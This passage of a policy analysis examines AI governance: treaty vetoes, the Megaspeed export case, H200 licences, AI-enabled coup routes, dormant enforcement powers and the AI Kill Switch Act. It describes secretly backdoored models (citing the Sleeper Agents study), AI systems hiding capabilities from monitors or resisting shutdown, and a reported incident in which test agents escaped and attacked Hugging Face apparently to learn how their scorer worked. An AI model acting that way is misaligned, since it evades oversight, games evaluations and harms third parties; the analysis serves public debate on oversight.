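A country can host chip factories without gaining political influence. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership in any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty but promises to follow it, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would have treaty obligations but no seat on the council that sets them.

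The United States and China would at first be the only members of this Executive Council. They would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and decide policy by consensus. Admitting other states would also take consensus, so either founder could block a candidate. The drafters cite the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

The two governments would have power even over small projects in other countries. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the banned amount, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at its site. Either could refuse or demand changes, although the technical body could agree in advance to favour certain safe activities. Brazil could not avoid this by staying out of the treaty, because the draft denies non-members any AI chips that could contribute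 to superintelligence without supervision.

Each founding superpower's veto makes it hard for the other to turn the treaty against it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The vetoes would not protect other countries, such as Brazil, if the two founders agreed, and either founder could use its veto to keep a limit in place after the danger had passed.

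### Megaspeed and the power not to act

The United States already runs a narrow regime of this kind through its export controls, which cover only advanced chips and a limited set of buyers. Its treatment of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how much discretion officials have even under controls this narrow.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement.

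On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a licence for American technology. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. The listing came 17 months after the visit and two weeks after the case became a national scandal.

The claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China is unproven, and the company denies it, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. American officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. But the attorney general said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy, according to CNN reporting cited by MeriTalk, and China calls the accusation groundless. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,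 has admitted an affair with Alice Huang.

Another unproven allegation is that Nvidia influenced the investigation. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents pursued the matter for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

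The established facts are enough to show a problem. Megaspeed had known of officials' interest since June 2025, so they had little reason to delay blacklisting it to avoid alerting it, as they sometimes do with suspects. They may have lacked evidence for a criminal charge, but the Entity List requires much less. The joint statement does not explain the delay, and no rule set a deadline for Commerce's decision. The delay was not limited to Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025.

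Nvidia acted much faster than the government, but privately. It publishes no notice when it puts a company on its "no sell" list, and the joint statement gives no reason for Megaspeed's inclusion. Five months later, Jensen Huang told an interviewer that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified in December 2026 that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the list and that he learned of it "sometime later", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Both statements could be true, since a cautious lawyer may cut off a customer without proof. But outsiders who relied on Nvidia's public assurances could not have known it had stopped selling to one of its largest buyers in Southeast Asia.

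Nvidia has since added a compliance chief and a board committee on export controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after a closed hearing that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company. Mast is a critic of Nvidia and the transcript is not public, so this is his opinion rather than a finding.

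### The approval of nearly 880,000 chips

Officials can also weaken a control by approving too many exceptions. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip that the United States had not let them buy. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) made this a rule and had officials judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supplies for American customers and that the buyer screened its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

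By May 2026, companies had applied to export 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter. These figures come from licensing records that Mast released in November. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* breaks them down by buyer. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the approvals covered at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips. Running at half their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days.

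The approvals show how much computing power officials were willing to let China have, but not how much China gained. The records list the orders as "not shipped". In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

The choice of buyers is also open to dispute. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approvals, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Being on that list does not prove that the army would have used these chips. Tencent runs China's largest messaging service, and Nvidia says the licences carried strict conditions. Huang argues that America benefits when the world's AI runs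 on American technology. An elected government may reasonably prefer licensed sales to a ban.

The government also had a financial interest in approving the sales. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that the government would take up to 25% of the revenue. If every approved chip had sold for about $30,000, that would have come to $6.6 billion. Nobody has shown that the money affected any particular licence, but a safety regulator should not earn more by granting licences.

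Specialists can restrain political discretion by objecting when a decision makes no technical sense. Current and former officials told The Wire China (2025) that the bodies that used to shape export controls had lost much of their staff. One former official compared this to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck at the time, which blocked harmless exports along with dangerous ones.

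### Could a regime make a coup easier?

The worst outcome of concentrated power is that somebody uses it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Ordinary coups need many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to keep the state running, and coups often fail because they refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need to persuade them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group might exploit this:

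- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or general replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him, so nobody remains who could refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains a model to behave normally in tests but to serve him later, once armies and ministries depend on it. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials alone can use a model that is far better than people at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

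Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalty is feasible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers planted a simple trigger in models much weaker than today's, so the experiment does not show that anyone could hide a plan for a coup. The other two routes require AI that can replace most of a government's workforce, which does not yet exist.

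A licensing regime that leaves only a few projects could make all three routes easier. A ministry would have fewer suppliers' models to compare. The licensed companies would keep their best models secret for good security reasons, but that secrecy would also make access more exclusive. A president who can withdraw a company's licence can demand favours from it. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for lawful federal activity adds to this danger, because the government could have a model that nobody else was allowed to build.

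If each AI project has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power, the number of projects affects the risk in two ways. With only one project, no comparable AI would be available to resist if it were captured. With five, the chance that at least one is captured rises to about 23%, but the chance that all five are is about one in three million. Having more projects is therefore safer if the others can stop a captured one, but more dangerous if a captured one can succeed before anyone reacts. The risks may not be independent, however, because a government that licenses all five projects could put pressure on all of them at once.

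Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable ones, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A licence could require all three, and inspectors can audit five projects more thoroughly than fifty. So licensing raises the risk of a coup mainly when it limits the number of projects without restricting what their owners and the government may do with them.

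MIRI's treaty, by contrast, would leave no licensed project at the frontier, which would remove the most dangerous kind of exclusive access while the treaty lasts. But Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the ban might be a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. That project would bring back the problem of who controls frontier AI, in its most severe form.

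### Would power concentrate anyway?

Power would be concentrated even without regulation, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models, and a few people run them. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner could gain unrivalled economic and military power, and that control would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". They concede that their treaty could enable authoritarian abuse, because it centralises chips and tracks researchers, but they claim that a halt carries less of this risk than the present course.

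They do not explain how they arrived at one to ten people. Boards, investors, employees and governments also influence AI companies, though recent events suggest that formal control can be fragile. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's board said on 17 November 2026 that it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, then did so six days later after the president and vice-president pressed its directors. The boards gave way to employees and politicians, but the public had no say in either decision.

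Competition also limits the leaders for now. Open-weight models match the best closed ones within about three to nine months, so an owner's advantage does not last long. This limit would weaken if AI systems began to do most AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that this feedback loop could produce far more capable systems within months or a few years, and a short lead could then become decisive.

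The claim that a halt is the lesser risk depends on that scenario. Someone who expects superintelligence soon is comparing a treaty with the possible rule of a few executives. But if progress is slow, the treaty would certainly create powers over researchers and datacenters to prevent a danger that may never arise. MIRI's researchers also expect superintelligence to escape its makers' control, in which case the executives would probably not end up ruling anyone. The argument about authoritarianism can therefore be only a secondary part of their case for a halt.

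The comparison also leaves out milder regimes between a worldwide halt and no regime at all. A government worried about concentrated power could require public safety reports and outside audits, and protect whistleblowers. These measures would limit what a developer could do in secret, without letting officials decide who may do research, but they might not be enough against superintelligence.

### Who checks the authority?

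Officials can misuse a power or fail to use it, and a check against one problem may worsen the other. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the government has to persuade a federal judge before it can halt a model, so an official who wanted to punish a company for its politics would need evidence. But a judge can rule only on the cases that officials bring, so this procedure would not compel the Commerce Department to act if it ignored a dangerous model, just as no court made it decide on Megaspeed.

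Deadlines and disclosure deal better with inaction. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on blacklisting within 30 days, according to Gulf News. The AI Overwatch Act would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, a requirement modelled on the oversight of arms sales, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) explains. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from a White House held by the majority's own party.

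Congress can already demand export licensing records under a 2018 law. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2025) announced such a request in December 2025, before the H200 rule. The public saw the figures only eleven months later, when Mast used his authority as chairman to publish them during the Nvidia scandal. Automatic publication, perhaps after a short delay to protect trade secrets, would not depend on a scandal or on who chairs a committee.

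For chip tracking, CSET recommends an independent server operator so that Nvidia would not be checking its own customers. The Megaspeed case shows the weakness of having Nvidia do this. BIS could still pressure the operator by threatening to withdraw its certificate, though a fixed term and published error rates would make that harder. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund instead describes software that the chip's owner controls, which protects the owner from spying but gives a possible smuggler partial control of the check.

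Dividing authority among departments has a mixed record. According to MeriTalk, the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote the rule on renting chips abroad, so one department's reluctance did not block it. In the Megaspeed case, the division seems to have caused delay. The Justice Department handled the criminal case while Commerce controlled the blacklist, and the Treasury Secretary publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. Shared authority works best if the law also specifies who must decide and when.

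Mutual inspection gives two rivals a reason to expose each other's violations, which is its great advantage over a single world authority. It could also protect smaller states if more of them had a vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft instead requires every council member's consent. Copying the chemical weapons rule would take the veto away from the United States and China, which might then refuse to join.

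Foreign inspectors would do little to protect citizens from monitoring by their own government. An American inspector in Beijing would look for hidden training runs, not for officials who used a researcher's file to silence him, and a Chinese inspector in California would do the same. At the fifth level, people would have to rely on their own courts, legislature and press for protection. These institutions are weakest in the countries where such monitoring is easiest to introduce, and a government able to monitor everyone could include judges and journalists.

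## Can governments build enforcement capacity now and use it only if needed?

Officials can misuse their powers over AI or fail to use them in time. Some researchers hope to reduce both risks through dormant capacity, meaning legal powers and technical means of restriction that a government sets up now and keeps ready, but uses only if a stated condition occurs.

Under the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, governments have built enforcement capacity that they cannot yet fully use. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it. Its organisation in Vienna has still built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which run every day and have detected every North Korean nuclear test. The organisation also trains inspectors, and in 2014 it sent a team to Jordan for a five-week exercise, but no country can demand a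 real inspection until the treaty takes effect.

An AI regime held in reserve would have five parts.

| Part | What has to run from the start | What can wait for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Rules on who may give an order, and when | The orders |
| Register of chips and sites | The register, with every sale and move | Seizing chips or switching them off |
| Shutdown procedures | Regular drills at datacenters | A real shutdown |
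| Inspectors | Recruitment, training, practice visits | Compulsory inspections |
| Agreements with other states | Talks, exchange of information | Joint limits on training |

A government cannot build the whole regime and leave it switched off, because only the items in the last column are dormant. A chip register has to be kept continuously, since officials who tried to compile one after a disaster would have to reconstruct years of resales. A government that wants a register in reserve therefore has to run the third level of the regime from the beginning and accept the risks of holding the data.

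### How much of it is ready

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technological readiness of their 35 measures as "High" if no technological hurdle remains, "Medium" if real use would take significant effort, and "Low" if no working prototype exists.

| Grade | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting datacenters, setting compute thresholds, tracking key researchers |
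| Medium | 12 | Moving chips into declared datacenters, defining dangerous capabilities, securing model weights |
| Low | 8 | Location tracking built into chips, usage limits built into chips, monitoring home computers, models that nobody can retrain |

The grades measure only technology. Tracking researchers scores "High" because governments already know how to follow people, so one of the most oppressive measures is also among the easiest to build. Hardware that enforces rules by itself is the weak point, and most of the plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues examined rely on at least one measure graded "Low". Nvidia's location software does not change the "Low" grade for location tracking, because that grade was for secure hardware that an owner could not defeat.

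Barnett and colleagues treat emergencies separately. If a dangerous AI system is running in datacenters, shutting it down is fairly simple once officials have found the machines, for instance from their internet addresses. Cloud companies, banks and online job markets could make it harder for the system to get more resources by checking that their customers are human. Barnett and colleagues are not sure that anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers.

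Barnett recommends five preparations that he thinks would impose relatively little burden today. Governments would track existing chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, pay for research on how to monitor chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information with rivals, such as the locations of major datacenters. Some of the details are more burdensome than this suggests. He would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power instead, which would immediately affect universities that run their own clusters. New chips would also work only if their location was verified, an active control that would affect every owner from the day of purchase.

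The staged plan in the appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives officials up to two years to find the smallest clusters. A government that already had a good register could skip much of that search.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill in Congress that comes closest to creating a dormant power is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Companies would have to keep a working way to switch off their most powerful AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would have no switch of its own.

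The bill applies to an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At half the chip's peak speed, that is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

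The Department would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules. A company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or a single suspicious account, and shut the system down. The Department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

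- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

An incident of the last kind need not hurt anyone. Read literally, the definition could include a programming assistant that switched off a permission check to finish a job faster. Because the order would have to be proportionate, the Secretary could hardly close down a major service over that, but would have the authority to step in.

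A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The Department would then check its compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Violating the Act could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days.

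### Would it have covered the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped from an OpenAI test of the models' cyber abilities and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked.

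Lieu and Moran cited the attack when they announced their bill, but the bill might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside a test. The Department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as taking place in a "controlled environment", which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide.

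Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt every new model from the law until at least the January after its release. The unreleased model had no customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only begun to reach selected partners in late June, so OpenAI could not have earned $500 million from either in 2025. The Department might avoid this problem by treating a company's whole family of models as one technology. It could also change the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires it to update every year, but it could not change the definition of an incident.

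OpenAI might also deny that its agents had an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). This seems too generous, since OpenAI had asked the models to exploit software but not to attack another company.

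Even a bill that clearly covered the incident would not have stopped it, because nobody knew whom to order while the attack was under way. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A later order could still have helped by preventing a second attack.

The published draft of the AI kill switch bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Critics who argued in Reason that the bill was a hasty reaction to a single incident were therefore wrong about its origin, though its sponsors could have revised it before introducing it.

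Deleting the exception for tests would be a poor solution, because developers deliberately try to make models deceive them or resist shutdown, and they would do less of this if each discovery gave the government grounds for an emergency order. A better exception would protect a test only while its effects stayed inside the test environment. The bill would also have to cover models that a company uses internally but does not sell.

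The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it to pass in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. Otherwise it lapses on 3 January. Crowell & Moring singles out chip exports as the AI subject on which Congress may act before then.

The bill's chances may improve in January, when Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44, so most bills will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the Kill Switch Act among the bipartisan proposals that the 60-vote threshold favours. President Trump could still veto it. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch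 as Democrats take Congress*). If every senator votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, including at least eleven from Republicans.

### The shutdown order of June 2026

Six weeks before the bill appeared, American officials used a power designed for exports to take two leading AI models offline. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

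The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic said that officials had described one narrow method, asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would effectively end all new frontier model releases.

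Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side described the technical changes behind the decision. The order also affected Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved and said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

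This episode is the best evidence so far on how a standby power over AI works. The power worked quickly because the models were on servers that Anthropic controlled. But the government had not published any conditions for using the power or an end date for the order. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a false alarm, because Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor and the government did not publish its evidence.

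### What should trigger the powers, and who can end them?

Officials could act on a model's training compute, on its results in capability tests, or on an incident. They know the training compute before a run begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability tests are a more direct measure of danger and can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but they are harder to design. Barnett and colleagues grade the definition of capability thresholds "Medium" and that of compute thresholds "High". Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off the development of a catastrophically dangerous one.

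Incidents are the most convincing evidence, but they come last, and someone still has to establish that AI caused them. Giella reports that outages and attacks disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November 2026, and that people renewed their calls for kill switches. The Trump administration insists that the incidents were not linked. A Secretary who had treated them as one AI attack might have shut down an unrelated system.

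Faster incident reports would help. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading developers to report incidents within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review.

How sure officials should be before they act depends on the cost of each mistake:

act if chance that the danger is real × loss from acting late > chance that it is not × cost of a false alarm

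Suppose that acting late does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary shutdown does 5. Officials should then act once the chance of real danger passes about 4.8%, and at that point 20 out of 21 alarms would be false. If they could instead slow the system down, doing only 0.5 units of harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. This is a good argument for starting with mild measures, provided they prevent the danger. Even a rational trigger could annoy companies and voters, because they would see many false alarms before a justified one.

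Stock exchanges have avoided some of these arguments by making both the halt and the restart of trading automatic. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. AI has no measure of danger as clear as a share index, so a person would have to decide when to begin enforcement, but lawmakers could still make it end automatically.

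Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, whereas the FRONTIER Act's orders would expire after a fixed period. A company that objects to a Kill Switch Act order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued it to reconsider, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Neither the request nor the appeal automatically suspends the order.

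Emergency powers without a firm end tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades, long after the hostages had come home. Congress had intended to be able to end such emergencies by a simple majority vote of both chambers, but the Supreme Court invalidated this kind of legislative veto in 1983. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

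Officials also have to practise ending a measure. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

### When does building in advance pay?

A government deciding whether to prepare can compare the expected benefit with the expected harm:

build if chance of need × loss averted > cost + chance of misuse × loss from misuse

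In this example, governments have a 5% chance of needing the capacity, and having it would then avert a loss of 100. Building it costs 0.5, and misuse would cause a loss of 50, all in the same unit. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Building is worthwhile if 5 is more than 0.5 + 50 × the chance of misuse, so the chance of misuse has to be below 9%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

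| Change | Building pays if the chance of misuse is below |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The chance of need is 20% | 39% |
| The chance of need is 1% | 1% |
| The capacity works only half the time | 4% |
| A government that waited would still be ready in time in 40% of cases | 5% |
| The loss from misuse is 200 | 2.25% |
| The loss from misuse is 5 | 90% |

The 9% limit on the chance of misuse applies to the whole life of the capacity. Over ten years, that allows only about 0.9% a year, which is a demanding standard.

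Officials can estimate only the cost in the ordinary way. Nobody knows the chance of need, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind and experts disagree about whether one will. The averted loss depends on whether a shutdown would work, which nobody can test against a system that doesn't exist. There are many precedents for misuse, but they don't show how often it happens, because people remember the powers that caused scandals. The formula still helps identify where two people disagree. Someone who puts the chance of need at 0.5% should oppose building the capacity even if no official would ever misuse it, while someone who puts it at 20% can accept a good deal of misuse.

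The last two rows suggest deciding on each part of the capacity separately, because officials can do great harm with files on researchers but little with a datacenter's shutdown drill. But the parts depend on one another. Without a register, a drill protects only the sites officials already know about, so adding up the parts' separate benefits would overstate the total.

### Objections to building early

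Thierer thinks the government would be "far more likely" to misuse the Kill Switch Act than to stop an emergency with it. The order of June 2026 partly supports him, because officials used a broad power they had, but they did so without the Act. If Congress refuses to write new powers, officials will still have old ones with fewer conditions. The bill would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But it leaves the export power unchanged, so officials could choose whichever law was more convenient. To limit their discretion, the bill would have to be the only legal way to shut down an American company's model.

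A crisis is also a bad time to write such a law. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, and many members complained that they had no time to read it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that governments may need an emergency before they take AI seriously. If they are right, governments that do not draft these powers carefully in advance may end up writing them in a hurry.

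Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's minimum and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This objection is stronger against detailed safety standards than against an off switch, because companies can compete to make a model safer but have less to gain from competing over whether they can turn it off.

Unused capacity decays. California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals and a large stock of ventilators after 2006, stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save less than $6 million a year, and no longer had them when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. A reserve for AI would go out of date much sooner, because developers replace their chips and software every few years. Inspectors could stay in practice by looking for smuggled chips, and companies could shut down part of a datacenter once a year to prove they still can. The Kill Switch Act requires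 the Department to renew its rules annually, but it does not expressly require anyone to test a switch before an emergency.

The main counterargument is that a government that waits may lose the chance to act. Barnett wants governments to move early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. The risk of waiting is much greater for some preparations than for others. The Commerce Department took two models offline with a letter, and Congress can write a law in weeks. But nobody can quickly trace chips that changed hands three times before anyone kept records, or recall weights that thieves have copied. The chip register and the protection of weights are therefore more urgent than the power to order a shutdown, although the shutdown power has its own bill in Congress.

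A register of datacenter chips is urgent and cannot be held in reserve, but it may turn out to be the wrong tool. If training moved to home computers, the register would cover the wrong machines, and the state would have collected the data for nothing. Lawmakers could limit that loss by giving the register an expiry date and requiring officials to delete the entries if Congress did not renew it.
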